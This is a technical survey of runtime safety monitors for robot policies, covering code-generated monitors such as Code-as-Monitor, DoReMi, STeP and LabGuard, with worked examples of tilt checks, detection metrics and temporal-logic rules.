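# Code-generated monitors and other runtime safeguards for robot policies: what they catch and what they miss

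## What a runtime safeguard checks, and where it sits

A runtime safeguard is a mechanism that checks or changes a robot's behaviour while the robot runs, from outside the program that chooses its actions. Industrial robots have long had simple safeguards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists speed and torque limits, virtual fences that confine the arm to a permitted zone, fault monitors and the emergency stop button. These suit a factory, where the operator can keep people out of the robot's reach and pressing the stop button usually ends the danger.

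Developers now want robots to work near people in homes, restaurants and hospitals. Many of these robots run on a policy, a learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and usually an instruction into actions. A speed limit still helps, but it is the same whether the robot is carrying an empty pan or a pan of hot oil. Researchers have therefore begun to add checks that depend on the task and the scene. Some write the checks by hand, some train a model to judge safety, and others have a language model write the checking program, which is called a code-generated monitor.

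### One control cycle

A robot arm at a kitchen counter might receive the instruction "put the pan on the stove" when the pan has food in it. A camera records an image, and sensors in the joints measure their angles. The policy takes the image, the joint angles and the instruction and outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions, such as the next 25 small displacements of the hand. A controller converts each displacement into motor commands. The arm moves the pan, the camera records a new image, and the cycle repeats.

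The policy receives no new image while the robot executes a chunk of actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a visual "blind spot". As an illustration, if the robot executes 25 actions at 50 per second, the blind spot lasts half a second, and a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres. A child's arm can enter the hand's path between one image and the next.

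A robot can carry out a sensible sequence of actions and still fail at its task. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it down. The gripper closes without securing the cup. The cause may be an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or a late movement. The command "close gripper" is the same in every case, so judging whether the robot completed the task requires knowing what happened to the objects.

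Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands. This excludes systems in which a language model only picks from a list of ready-made skills. In a typical VLA, an image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, a large language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movements.

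The usual training method explains why these movements carry no guarantee. Developers collect demonstrations, often by steering the robot remotely, and adjust the policy π until it assigns high probability to what the demonstrators did. For a demonstration with instruction l, observations o and actions a, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, l),

averaged over all demonstrations. Nothing in that sum refers to contact force, heat or the distance to a person. The resulting actions are careful only so far as the demonstrators were careful in situations like the present one, and the most dangerous situations are the hardest to demonstrate. Kawaharazuka and colleagues note that recording examples in which a person unexpectedly enters the workspace is itself risky. Some developers add safety to the training objective. SafeVLA, a method that Li and colleagues describe, maximises task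 reward while holding the expected safety cost under a budget. An expected cost is an average over runs, though, so a policy can meet the budget and still hurt someone on a particular afternoon.

### Plan, action, scene

A safeguard can intervene before the robot moves, as commands pass from the policy to the motors, or during the motion, based on what the sensors record.

Some robots have a planner above the policy that lists the steps in advance, such as taking the pan, setting it on the burner and turning the burner on, and a plan check examines that list. SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 simulated household tasks that Li and colleagues review, includes the instruction to place bread on the stove and turn it on. No single movement is too fast or too forceful, and the cameras show bread on a cold stove until the last step. The hazard comes from the combination of steps, which only the plan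 contains ahead of time. Planners seldom catch such hazards unaided. In the SafeAgentBench experiments, the most cautious of the eight agents refused 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. Plan checks are less useful for VLAs, because a policy that goes straight from image to movement may produce no list of steps, which leaves only the instruction to check.

Suppose the plan is sound and the kitchen is in order, but the next movement would swing the robot's elbow into the cook's shoulder. "Carry the pan to the stove" passes any plan check, and a check on the observed scene detects nothing wrong until the elbow is already close or touching. An action check computes where the proposed movement would put the arm and can block it before the arm moves. The check needs an estimate of where the cook is standing, which often comes from the same cameras that feed the policy.

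The remaining case is a pan that slips in the gripper and tips. The plan is right, and the commands match those of a good run. Only a measurement of the pan itself reveals the problem, so a scene check has to track the pan during and after the motion. It might raise an alarm when the pan tilts by more than 15 degrees or slides 2 centimetres down in the gripper.

These checks also run at very different rates. Li and colleagues put the rate at around 100 per second for geometric checks on the motion, and around one per second for monitors that query a large vision-language model. At the speed assumed above, the hand travels half a metre between two of the slower checks.

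### Monitors, filters, rules and learned verdicts

A monitor returns "fine" or "violated", and a violation may trigger a stop or a new plan. A safety filter replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. If the policy proposes to move the hand 5 centimetres towards the cook, but the hand can move only 2 centimetres without coming too close, a monitor can stop the arm, while a filter shortens the movement to 2 centimetres. In the common form that Li and colleagues give, the filter selects the permitted action with the smallest squared distance from the proposed one. Many filters define "permitted" through a control barrier function, a quantity that stays positive while the robot is safe. Such a filter cannot deal with the bread on the stove, since no small change to a hand movement removes that hazard.

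Safeguards also differ in where their verdicts come from, which is how *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) groups the roughly 150 methods it surveys for judging robot behaviour. A written rule is a criterion fixed before the run, such as "the pan tilts by less than 15 degrees". It takes little compute to evaluate, it gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can read it. Its verdict is useful only if the rule captures what matters and the tilt estimate is correct. A learned detector gets its verdict from a trained model. SAFE, one of the better-known examples, trains a small predictor on the internal activations of a VLA, and the predictor's score rises when the activations resemble those from earlier failed runs. Developers don't have to specify what a failure looks like, but the verdict is less dependable the more the robot's situation differs from the runs used to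 train and calibrate the detector.

Code-generated monitors such as Code-as-Monitor are rule-based, because a program runs the check even though a model writes that program. Wan and colleagues classify Code-as-Monitor this way.

### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A safeguard can let a bad run pass (a miss) or raise an alarm when nothing was wrong (a false alarm). The counts below are invented and describe a detector that monitored 100 runs.

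| Invented counts | Alarm | No alarm | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run went wrong | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Run went well | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |

This detector missed 25% of the bad runs and raised a false alarm on 10% of the good ones. Most detectors output a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the alarm sounds. With a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 18 of the 20 bad runs but raise 24 false alarms.

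To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good run. For example, 20 bad runs and 80 good ones make 1,600 pairs. If the bad run has the higher score in 1,392 of them, the AUROC is 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

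A detector with a high AUROC can still work poorly in practice. A score that rises only after the pan has hit the floor may count as much toward AUROC as one that rises before. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare failures are. If one run in 100 fails instead of one in five, and the miss and false-alarm rates stay as in the table, then over 10,000 runs the detector catches 75 of the 100 failures and raises 990 false alarms. About 93% of its alarms are then false, and operators tend to switch off a detector with that many false alarms.

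### Safety violations and task failures

The table doesn't define "went wrong", and for protecting people that definition matters more than small differences in AUROC. A task failure is a run that misses its goal, for example because the cup never reaches the shelf. A safety violation is a breach of a safety requirement during the run, such as the arm hitting a person. A robot can hit someone and still put the cup on the shelf, or it can stop halfway without harming anyone. If researchers label runs by task outcome, a run in which the robot hits someone but places the cup counts as a success, and a detector that raises an alarm on it is charged with a false alarm.

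*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robot policies that complete their tasks also break safety rules. It used two existing simulated test suites, one of tabletop tasks and one of kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks or success criteria, and scored each run against up to eight kinds of safety rule. For example, the rules cap contact forces at 200 newtons and allow the robot to move an uninvolved object by no more than 5 millimetres. Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but those fifteen broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of their runs. In the kitchen suite, 38 to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule.

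These percentages depend on strict limits. A salt shaker pushed 6 millimetres counts as a violation, and the simulated scenes contain no people, so the figures do not estimate injuries. VLA-Adapter, the policy with the best tabletop safety record, succeeded in 97.6% of its runs and broke a rule in 18.0%. A perfect detector of task failure, with an AUROC of 1, would raise an alarm only on the 2.4% of runs that failed. Even if every one of those runs also broke a rule, the detector would catch only 2.4 of every 18 unsafe runs, or 13%. OpenVLA-7B, a weaker policy, broke a rule in 22.6% of its tabletop runs and completed the task in a little under half of those, so a perfect failure detector would catch just over half of its unsafe runs. As policies improve at their tasks, failure detection catches a smaller share of unsafe runs.

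Many published detectors for VLAs are failure detectors in this sense. Wan and colleagues sort methods by what their scores indicate, and their table lists SAFE and a similar detector, Sentinel, under failure and uncertainty. Barrier functions and temporal-logic rules are in a separate row for safety constraints. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) presents a detector that combines how far the policy's internal features deviate from the training data with how much successive overlapping action chunks disagree. The paper reports that the detector can miss a policy that stops with confidence or ignores its instruction, because the features and actions remain consistent. It also warns that a robot working around people cannot rely on these predictions alone.

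The benchmark *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) suggests a closer link between skill and safety. All four policies it reports on were unsafe, but the more capable ones were generally safer. It treats safety as part of competence in perception and control, and doubts that a constraint added afterwards can provide it. The tabletop results of Fan and colleagues fit this pattern only loosely, since GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B but followed the safety rules less often (72.0% of runs versus 77.4%). Even a firm link would not show that failure detectors work as safety devices, because it would relate the averages of different policies, while a detector has to tell apart individual runs of the same policy.

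### How common safeguards are

Kawaharazuka and colleagues reported in October 2025 that most VLA systems had no mechanism for detecting failures and treated a failure as the end of the run. Systems often also had no way to detect a person who unexpectedly entered the workspace. Earlier that year, Kojima and colleagues also found "much room to study" measures that act after deployment and before an incident.

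Little had changed by August 2026. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) maps 21 systems or groups of methods by where the main work remains when they are moved to a new robot. None landed in the row for safe stopping and recovery, and the survey concludes that this ability is not yet a central research target. A system with a working safeguard could still sit in another row, because each entry got only one position, and the three researchers who placed the entries all agreed on the row for only 10 of the 21. Wan and colleagues did collect roughly 150 methods, but many of them score finished runs or supply rewards for training, and never act while a robot is moving.

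## Writing a monitor from images and an instruction

An engineer can write a tilt limit for one pan in a few minutes, but a household robot handles too many objects for anyone to write every limit in advance. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) uses a vision-language model to write the limits instead. Before each step of a task, the model receives images of the scene, lists the conditions the step has to meet and writes a short program that checks them while the robot moves.

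### From an instruction to a program

In one of the paper's examples, a robot must carry a pan of bread to the stove without dropping the bread. Two cameras, one in front and one above, record colour images and depth. GPT-4o, a vision-language model made by OpenAI, receives the colour images and the instruction. It returns the next subgoal, such as moving the pan to the stove, and a list of constraints in plain language.

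Some constraints apply during the motion. The hand must keep hold of the handle, the bread must stay in the pan, and the pan must stay level. Others apply when the motion ends, such as the pan being directly above the stove. The program has to distinguish the two. The pan is far from the stove for most of the motion, so checking its final position from the start would stop every run. Checking tilt only at the end would miss a pan that tipped halfway and then became level again.

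Checking a constraint on the motion can reveal a failure before or after it happens. Zhou and colleagues call detection reactive when the robot has already failed, for example when the bread is no longer in the pan. An alarm when the pan tilts is proactive, because the bread may still be inside and the robot can level the pan.

Each constraint then has to become something a program can measure. Zhou and colleagues trained a segmentation model, ConSeg, which takes a constraint and an image and marks the pixels of the objects involved, then those of the part that matters, such as the pan's surface or its handle. It also outputs whether to treat that part as a point, a line or a surface. The software combines the marked pixels with depth readings from both cameras into a cloud of 3D points, removes outliers and keeps a few representative points, at least three for a surface. The paper calls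 the connected points a constraint element. Positions of the robot's hand come from its joint angles rather than the cameras.

ConSeg's training images of robots came only from pick-and-place demonstrations. On the team's own test set, its masks of object parts scored 60.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct masks, compared with 23.4 for LISA, the earlier model it builds on. With that much error remaining, a point could still land beside the part it should mark.

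GPT-4o then receives the images again, with the numbered elements drawn on top, and writes a Python function. The function takes the recent positions of the hand and every element, and a flag for whether the motion has finished. It returns true or false and a short reason. Because the inputs include past positions, the function can also check whether an object has moved 2 centimetres or turned by 180 degrees. The following program illustrates this format, with a pan as element 0 and a burner as element 1.

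```python
def constraint_monitor(end_effector, element_position, is_finished):
    pan = element_position[-1, 0]          # three points, latest frame
    burner = element_position[-1, 1, 0]    # one point, latest frame
    if is_finished:                        # at the end of the motion
        offset = np.linalg.norm(pan.mean(axis=0)[:2] - burner[:2])
        ok, reason = offset < 0.05, "pan is over the burner"
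    else:                                  # throughout the motion
        normal = np.cross(pan[1] - pan[0], pan[2] - pan[0])
        tilt = np.degrees(np.arccos(abs(normal[2]) / np.linalg.norm(normal)))
        ok, reason = tilt < 15, "pan tilts less than 15 degrees"
    return ok, reason
```

Before the robot moves, the system runs every branch of the new program on the current positions, and GPT-4o rewrites the program if an error occurs. During the motion, a point-tracking model called CoTracker follows the elements from frame to frame, and the program rechecks their new positions without calling GPT-4o again. If the program returns false, the robot stops and GPT-4o plans again, with the reason included in its input.

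### The tilt check in numbers

Suppose the three points on the pan are a = (0, 0, 0), b = (0.20, 0, 0.04) and c = (0, 0.20, 0), in metres. Point b is 4 centimetres higher than the other two. The program computes the surface normal, a vector at right angles to the pan:

n = (b − a) × (c − a) = (0.20, 0, 0.04) × (0, 0.20, 0) = (−0.008, 0, 0.04).

The tilt is the angle between this normal and the vertical:

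tilt = arccos(0.04 / √(0.008² + 0.04²)) = 11.3°.

The limit is 15 degrees, so the check passes.

Suppose the depth camera read point b too low, and its true height is 6 centimetres. The true normal is then (−0.012, 0, 0.04) and the tilt is 16.7 degrees, which breaks the limit. The code has no bug, but it still returns "true" because it calculates the tilt from the wrong reading. The depth error here is 2 centimetres, but about 0.65 centimetres would have been enough to hide the violation, because the tilt reaches 15 degrees when b is 5.36 centimetres high.

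The monitor tolerates less error when the points are closer together. If b and c were each only 10 centimetres from a, half the earlier error, about 0.33 centimetres, could hide the same tilt of 16.7 degrees. If the policy gets its images from the same camera, one bad reading can cause errors in both the policy and the monitor, which is a common-cause failure.

### DoReMi, the system it was compared with

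A simpler design queries a model repeatedly while the robot moves. In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the next step and its constraints, such as "robot holds box". Every 0.2 seconds, the vision-language model BLIP-2 receives a camera image and can answer only yes or no to whether the constraint is satisfied. A "no" ends the current step and triggers a new plan.

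This needs no depth camera, tracker or tolerance, but each verdict depends on what the model can work out from a single image. One image is often enough to detect a dropped box. Guo and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot that had a 4% chance of dropping its box in each second of transport. The robot completed 94% of its runs with DoReMi and 46% with Inner Monologue, an earlier system that checks only at the end of each step.

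For their comparison, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt DoReMi with GPT-4o in place of both BLIP-2 and the original planner. GPT-4o is generally more capable than BLIP-2, but Guo and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning BLIP-2 on 128 image-text pairs, which raised success in a food-collecting task on a real humanoid from 20% to 90%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a small model trained for the job would perform.

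### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The table shows the share of runs in which the robot completed its task. In the block tests, the base policy already used GPT-4o to judge from an image when to move to the next step.

| Task and disturbance | Base policy | With DoReMi | With Code-as-Monitor | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks; 0.3 chance of a drop per time step | 21.7% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 60 |
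| Stack blocks; placement off by up to 3 cm | 15.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% | 60 |
| Sweep half of 40 blocks into an area | 0% | 16.7% | 75.0% | 60 |
| Pour tea; four settings | 10–20% | 0% | 30–50% | 10 per setting |
| Real arm; a person moves the object | 0% | 79% | about 95% | 120 |
| Real arm; a person takes the object from the hand | 0% | 69% | 93% | 120 |

The 88.3% and 76.7% in the first row are 53 and 46 successes in 60 runs. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so this row alone is weak evidence of a difference. The sweeping task shows a much clearer difference, with 45 successes against 10. The robot had to stop when 16 to 24 of the 40 blocks were inside the marked area. A program can count the tracked points in an area, while GPT-4o had to estimate the number from an image.

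Pouring tea is the most informative test, although each setting had only 10 runs. The simulated robot had to keep the teapot level on the way to the cup and then tilt it. Without a monitor, it succeeded in 7 of 40 runs across the four settings. With DoReMi, it succeeded in none, even in the setting without disturbances. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o misjudging the teapot's tilt from single images. A monitor that stops the robot needlessly often enough is worse than no monitor, because it interrupts runs that might have succeeded. With Code-as-Monitor, the robot succeeded in 16 of the 40 runs, which is a clear improvement but still a poor success rate.

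Writing one program per subgoal also used less computation than repeated queries. When the robot had to put a pen in a holder, runs averaged 102 seconds with Code-as-Monitor and 178 with DoReMi, including model calls. GPT-4o processed about 26,000 tokens (units of text or image input and output) per run, compared with 55,000 for DoReMi.

The real-robot trials used an industrial arm with a four-fingered hand and twelve objects, including soft toys, clear bottles and a plate. The grasping policy planned its whole motion in advance and didn't react to changes, so it failed every time a person moved the object or pulled it out of the hand. Zhou and colleagues also set two longer tasks in a cluttered scene, with ten trials each. In one, the robot had to clear everything off the table except toy animals, and it succeeded in 60% of trials with Code-as-Monitor and 10% with DoReMi. In the other, it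 had to pick up the animals in order of their distance from the fruit while a person moved things around, and it succeeded in 90% of trials with Code-as-Monitor and none with DoReMi.

Further experiments tested how much the results depend on each part of the system. The robot had to stand a book upright on a shelf, with 40 runs per version. The complete system succeeded in 65% of runs. With the front camera alone, success fell to 40%, because objects hid one another and GPT-4o misidentified surfaces as lines and lines as points. With keypoints from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, in place of ConSeg's points, success fell to 42.5%, because judging whether a book is upright takes two precise points on its edge, which DINOv2 did not supply. With only the reactive checks, success was 57.5% and an average run took 148 seconds instead of 93, since the robot had to repair failures it could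 have prevented.

Zhou and colleagues describe the monitor as independent of the policy and ran it with four different controllers, but none was a large VLA such as π0.5. Code-as-Monitor works one subgoal at a time and needs a signal that each subgoal is finished, which a VLA may not provide.

### What the success rates leave out

All of these figures are task success rates. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates. They argue that a success rate for individual judgements does not suit a program that runs continuously, and that no standard exists for scoring proactive detection. Such detection is hard to score because if the robot levels the pan in time, no bread falls, and nothing visible proves that the alarm was right.

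False alarms can still be counted, though. Gao and colleagues point out that preventing a failure does not make the alarm false, and that counting false alarms takes independent labels for failures or their precursors. Such labels are easy to get in a simulator, because the software records the true tilt of the pan at every moment. A researcher could compare the true tilt with the monitor's output throughout the run and count the disagreements.

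Some of the published results allow rough estimates of how often the monitor misses a disturbance. In the real-arm trials, the policy never succeeded after a disturbance without an alert, so the monitor must have detected the disturbance in every successful trial. It therefore missed at most about 5% of the moved objects and 7% of the removed ones. Both disturbances were large and easy to define, and these figures don't measure false alarms.

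Another test, in the simulator RLBench, suggests a much higher miss rate on some tasks. The policy had no way to recover from a failure, so Zhou and colleagues discarded every run that the monitor flagged and scored 1,000 unflagged runs per task. When the task was to sweep dirt into a dustpan, the policy succeeded in 91.6% of runs without the monitor and in 94.0% of the unflagged runs. If the monitor raised no false alarms, the policy needed about 1,026 runs to get 940 successes. About 86 of those runs would have failed, and the monitor missed 60 of them, or about 70%. The same calculation for putting an object in a drawer gives a miss rate of about 17%. Both estimates assume that the policy failed equally often in the two sets of runs, and any false alarms would lower them. Even so, the quality of generated checks may vary a lot from task to task.

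The DoReMi figures from RLBench are harder to trust. In all six tasks, the success rate with DoReMi is exactly 3.3 percentage points lower than with the policy alone. Six separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same gap.

Guo and colleagues published error counts for the original DoReMi. In the simulated food-collecting task, BLIP-2 without fine-tuning made 138 judgements, with 78 true positives, 27 false negatives, 8 false positives and 25 true negatives. The paper does not define whether "positive" means that the constraint holds or that the robot has broken it. Under either definition, BLIP-2 missed about a quarter of the violations and raised a false alarm in about a quarter of the other cases, because the false negative rate (27 of 105, or 26%) and the false positive rate (8 of 33, or 24%) were similar. Fine-tuning reduced these rates to 6% and 3%.

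Even a low false-alarm rate per query can interrupt many runs. At five queries a second, a 3% rate would interrupt 78% of ten-second runs if the errors were independent (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78). Consecutive images look alike, so real errors probably come in clusters and interrupt fewer runs. Evaluations should therefore report a monitor's false-alarm rate per run or per hour as well as per query.

*FRAMES* (2026) presents a monitor for humanoid robots, a model that judges images from several cameras and writes no code. In per-trial results, the monitor missed 2 of 50 failures (4%) and raised false alarms on 4 of 50 successful runs (8%). Both missed failures were failed grasps that it labelled as still in progress after the motion had ended.

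### How generated checks go wrong

The program checks only the constraints that GPT-4o listed. If a child is standing by the stove and the list covers only the pan, the bread and the handle, the monitor raises no alarm when the pan swings towards the child. Running every branch of the program in advance cannot reveal an omitted constraint, because no branch checks for it. Zhou and colleagues' prompt may encourage omissions, since it tells GPT-4o to avoid "overly detailed constraints". Its worked example, placing one block on another, lists no constraints for the grasping motion.

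The program receives positions, so it can detect only failures that show up as movement or rotation. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a gripper that pulls a drawer in the wrong direction, so that neither the drawer nor the tracked points move. The monitor also can't detect the running water or noise from a half-closed tap. Nor can it detect heat or contact force, which both matter a great deal for injuries.

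A program can also run without an error message but compute the wrong tilt. Suppose GPT-4o treats the pan in the worked example as a line from a to c. Both points are at height zero, so the program computes a tilt of 0 degrees however high b rises. Small details of the code can also cause a false alarm. The direction of the normal depends on the order of the points. If GPT-4o lists them in the other order and leaves out the absolute value, the program computes a tilt of 168.7 degrees and the robot stops at once, although its pan is within the limit.

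Tolerances are another weak point. Zhou and colleagues set the limits by hand for common tasks, and GPT-4o chose them for unfamiliar ones. They found the system robust to the choice in common settings but did not study more varied conditions. A tilt limit of 15 degrees may be fine for bread. But if a pan is 20 centimetres across and holds oil to 2 centimetres below the rim, the oil reaches the rim at 11.3 degrees (tan 11.3° = 2/10) and would spill well before the alarm.

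Finally, the tracker can lose a point or confuse it with another. This happened in the sweeping task, where many points lay close together, and Zhou and colleagues blame the resulting miscounts for the success rate of only 75%. Losing a point can be more dangerous when a robot is carrying something. If all three points slide from the pan onto the counter behind it, the program measures the counter's tilt and reports that the pan is level.

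### Later systems

Some later work reduces these errors by restricting what the model writes. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model write a formula in signal temporal logic instead of a program. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions that must hold always, eventually or until some event, within set time windows. The model builds the formula from a fixed library of predicates, such as whether the hand has grasped an object. It can still pick the wrong predicate or limit, but it can't get the cross product wrong, because engineers write the code that evaluates each predicate. Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that this approach restricts the robot's skills to a closed library.

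The formula also has a numerical value, called its robustness, which gives the margin by which the robot meets or breaks a requirement. For the rule that the pan must always tilt by less than 15 degrees, it is

ρ = minimum over time of (15° − tilt).

The reading of 11.3 degrees gives a margin of 3.7 degrees, and the true tilt of 16.7 degrees gives −1.7. An engineer could allow for sensor error by requiring a larger margin. In the worked example, a 2-centimetre depth error made the tilt reading 5.4 degrees too low, so the engineer could require a margin of at least 5.4 degrees. The monitor would then have raised an alarm on the pan, but it would also raise more false alarms on pans that are level enough.

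*STeP* also changes how long a constraint lasts. In Code-as-Monitor, GPT-4o writes a new list of constraints for every subgoal, so it can leave out one that should still apply. In *STeP*, Torshizi and colleagues have the model write one formula for the whole task, and their software copies every lasting safety requirement into each step.

*STeP* tests its system on simulated tabletop tasks with added requirements on space, timing and logic. The robot safely completed 80% of the 49 combinations of task and requirement, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a small VLA. *STeP* moves the robot with a conventional motion planner and controller, and the controller also works to increase the margin. A safe run may be due as much to the controller as to the monitor, so these percentages don't measure how many violations the monitor would miss if a VLA controlled the robot.

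In *T-Rex* (2025), a vision-language model chooses a tool for extracting each object's geometry before it writes the constraint functions, which might help it avoid constraining the wrong points and surfaces. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses executable safety logic to check the planned actions of simulated household agents that run on GPT-4o. These actions are higher-level than the motor commands of a VLA.

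Several projects put the checks into the program that controls the robot. *VLCP* (2026), which cites Code-as-Monitor, has a model revise the control code during the task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) proposes robot programs with explicit parts for verification, stopping and recovery, so that software can inspect them before the robot moves. This inspection can confirm that a program contains a tilt check, but not that 15 degrees is the right limit, which depends on the pan. Putting the checks in the control program also makes them less independent of it, because a model that misunderstands the task may write the same mistake into both the movement and its check.

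*LabGuard* (2026) is one of two systems from that year that attach their checks to learned policies. It compiles monitors from written laboratory rules. In its main runs, the safety layer itself recorded the violations, so any violation it failed to recognise is missing from the count. Only a pouring experiment had an independent check of the outcome.

*VLA-Corrector* (2026) adds a monitor to the VLA π0.5 without retraining it. The paper compares a learned detector, which uses only what the robot can observe, with written rules that use exact object positions from the simulator. The learned detector came within 2.4 percentage points of the rules. A code-generated monitor would have to estimate those positions from camera images, as in the pan example, and could easily lose the rules' small advantage.

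## Turning written safety rules into executable checks

Code-as-Monitor checks only the constraints that GPT-4o generates, but laboratory manuals, chemical data sheets and machine safety standards already contain rules for many hazards. A robot can't apply these rules directly because its software works with numbers and object names rather than sentences. A person or a model first has to translate each rule into a condition on the values and objects the software tracks.

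### One rule from a laboratory manual

Hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach, release toxic chlorine gas when mixed. *LabGuard*, a system for robots in simulated laboratories, uses this hazard as its main example. The written rule is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." A language model, called the grounder, turns this rule into six fields.

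| Field | Value for this rule | Use in the finished check |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Selects the function that does the checking |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | Tells the function which chemicals to look for |
| Actions in scope | Pour, transfer, mix | Determines when the check runs |
| Predicate | The destination container does not already hold an incompatible substance | Gives the condition to test |
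| Severity | High | Sets the priority in the log |
| Response | Block | Determines what happens to a forbidden action |

The written rule names only one of the two chemicals, so the grounder has to get the other from the context. The translation also turns "mix" into three robot actions and the prohibition into a condition on the contents of one container.

The fields and their permitted values form a fixed schema that every rule has to fit. The schema has 15 constraint types, such as temperature limits, container capacity and waste handling. To train the grounder, the developers collected 203 rules from manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, and expanded them to 812 examples by rewording them. Five annotators reviewed every example and decided its labels by majority vote. The best version of the grounder combines a fine-tuned language model with simple text matching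 for chemical names.

### From six fields to a running check

An ordinary program then compiles the fields into a monitor. It uses the constraint type to select a ready-made function from a library and fills in the substances and any limits. It rejects the rule if a field is missing, a chemical isn't in its register, or the library has no suitable function. The language model is not used after this point, including while the robot is moving.

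For the acid rule, the function looks up both substances in a table of incompatible pairs:

compatible(x, y) = 1 if neither substance is on the other's list, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose beaker A holds 40 millilitres of hydrochloric acid and flask B holds sodium hypochlorite, and the policy proposes to pour A into B. The software compares the action's label, "pour", with the scope of every monitor and activates those that match. The acid monitor reads the contents of both containers from the software's record of the laboratory. It finds the pair in the table and blocks the action before the arm moves.

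If flask B held water, the monitor would allow the action and the software would update its record to show acid in B. A later attempt to pour sodium hypochlorite into B would fail the check. The monitor doesn't simulate chemical reactions, so it would allow any dangerous pair missing from the table.

### What the compiled monitors caught

*LabGuard* tested its monitors on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe. The software replayed each scenario's states and actions, so every monitor received correct information about the containers. The table compares monitors by who or what filled in the six fields.

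| Source of the fields | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms (of 30 safe scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching only | 34 | 9 |
| Best automatic grounder | 41 | 7 |
| Human labels | 54 | 4 |

The best grounder missed 29 unsafe scenarios. Every version missed 16 of these because the schema could not express what they required, such as tracking the heat of a reaction. Monitors built from human labels caught the other 13, so the grounder missed those because of errors in its translation. The scoring is somewhat noisy, since even a run without any safety layer was scored as having 7 catches and one false alarm.

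The accuracy of the predicates had little effect on how many unsafe scenarios the monitors caught. When the test rules came from the same kinds of source as the training rules, the grounder's predicates scored 87.5% for overlap with the human labels. On rules from an unfamiliar source, this fell to 20.4%, but the share of unsafe scenarios caught only fell from 58.6% to 58.2%. The paper's explanation is that a monitor mainly has to run on the right actions, because the library function already contains most of the logic. Its overlap score also penalises harmless differences, such as "80 < temp" instead of "temp > 80". The scenarios may also have broken their rules by wide margins. A monitor with the wrong temperature limit can still catch liquid that is far too hot, but it could make mistakes near the limit.

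According to the paper's abstract, unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% "after monitor compilation", but both figures come from robots with monitors. The rate was 39.5% with monitors compiled from an untrained grounder's output and 23.8% with monitors from the best grounder. Monitors built by text matching alone did better than those from the untrained grounder, at 34.2%. The results table has no row for an unmonitored robot, so these figures don't show how many unsafe events the monitors prevented.

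A pouring test did include an unmonitored robot. The developers chose a weak policy and a scene likely to cause unsafe behaviour, and ran each version 30 times. With the full safety layer, successful runs rose from 3 to 12, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. The main text describes the scorer as an oracle independent of the safety layer, but according to the appendix, the violation counts come from replaying each run through the same compiled-monitor checker. Any violation the checker can't recognise is therefore missing from both counts. The success counts don't depend on the checker in this way.

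The pouring test also provides little evidence about written rules, because most of the improvement came from a filter that keeps the arm within fixed limits on position, joint angle and speed. With that filter alone, the robot succeeded in 30% of runs and averaged 0.9 violations per run. With only the planning checks or only the chemical checks, it averaged at least 1.5.

In 14 ordinary laboratory tasks, the safety layer changed fewer than 0.5% of the robot's actions, and the success rate didn't fall in any task. The pouring runs lasted about 500 actions, so a rate of 0.3% means one or two changed actions per run.

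### Rules about order

The acid rule applies to a single action and the state of the containers at that moment. Many other safety rules concern the order of events, such as putting on gloves before opening a bottle, and linear temporal logic can express them. It resembles the signal temporal logic in *STeP*, but its formulas describe a sequence of steps instead of measured times. Its operators include G ("at every step"), F ("at some step from now on") and "until".

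Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, a conference paper from 2024, use the household rule that a robot has to enter the living room before the bathroom. This has the general form "never A until B":

¬A W B,

where A means "the robot is in the bathroom", B means "the robot is in the living room", ¬ means "not" and W is the "weak until" operator. The formula is true if A stays false until B becomes true. If B never becomes true, A has to stay false throughout. The ordinary "until" operator would also require B to happen eventually, so the robot would have to visit the living room even when its task didn't involve the bathroom.

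Software can check the formula with a small automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions. The automaton for this rule starts in a "waiting" state. If the robot enters the living room first, the automaton moves to "released", and the robot may then go anywhere. If the robot enters the bathroom first, the automaton moves to "violated". The monitor only has to store the automaton's current state, however long the robot has been running.

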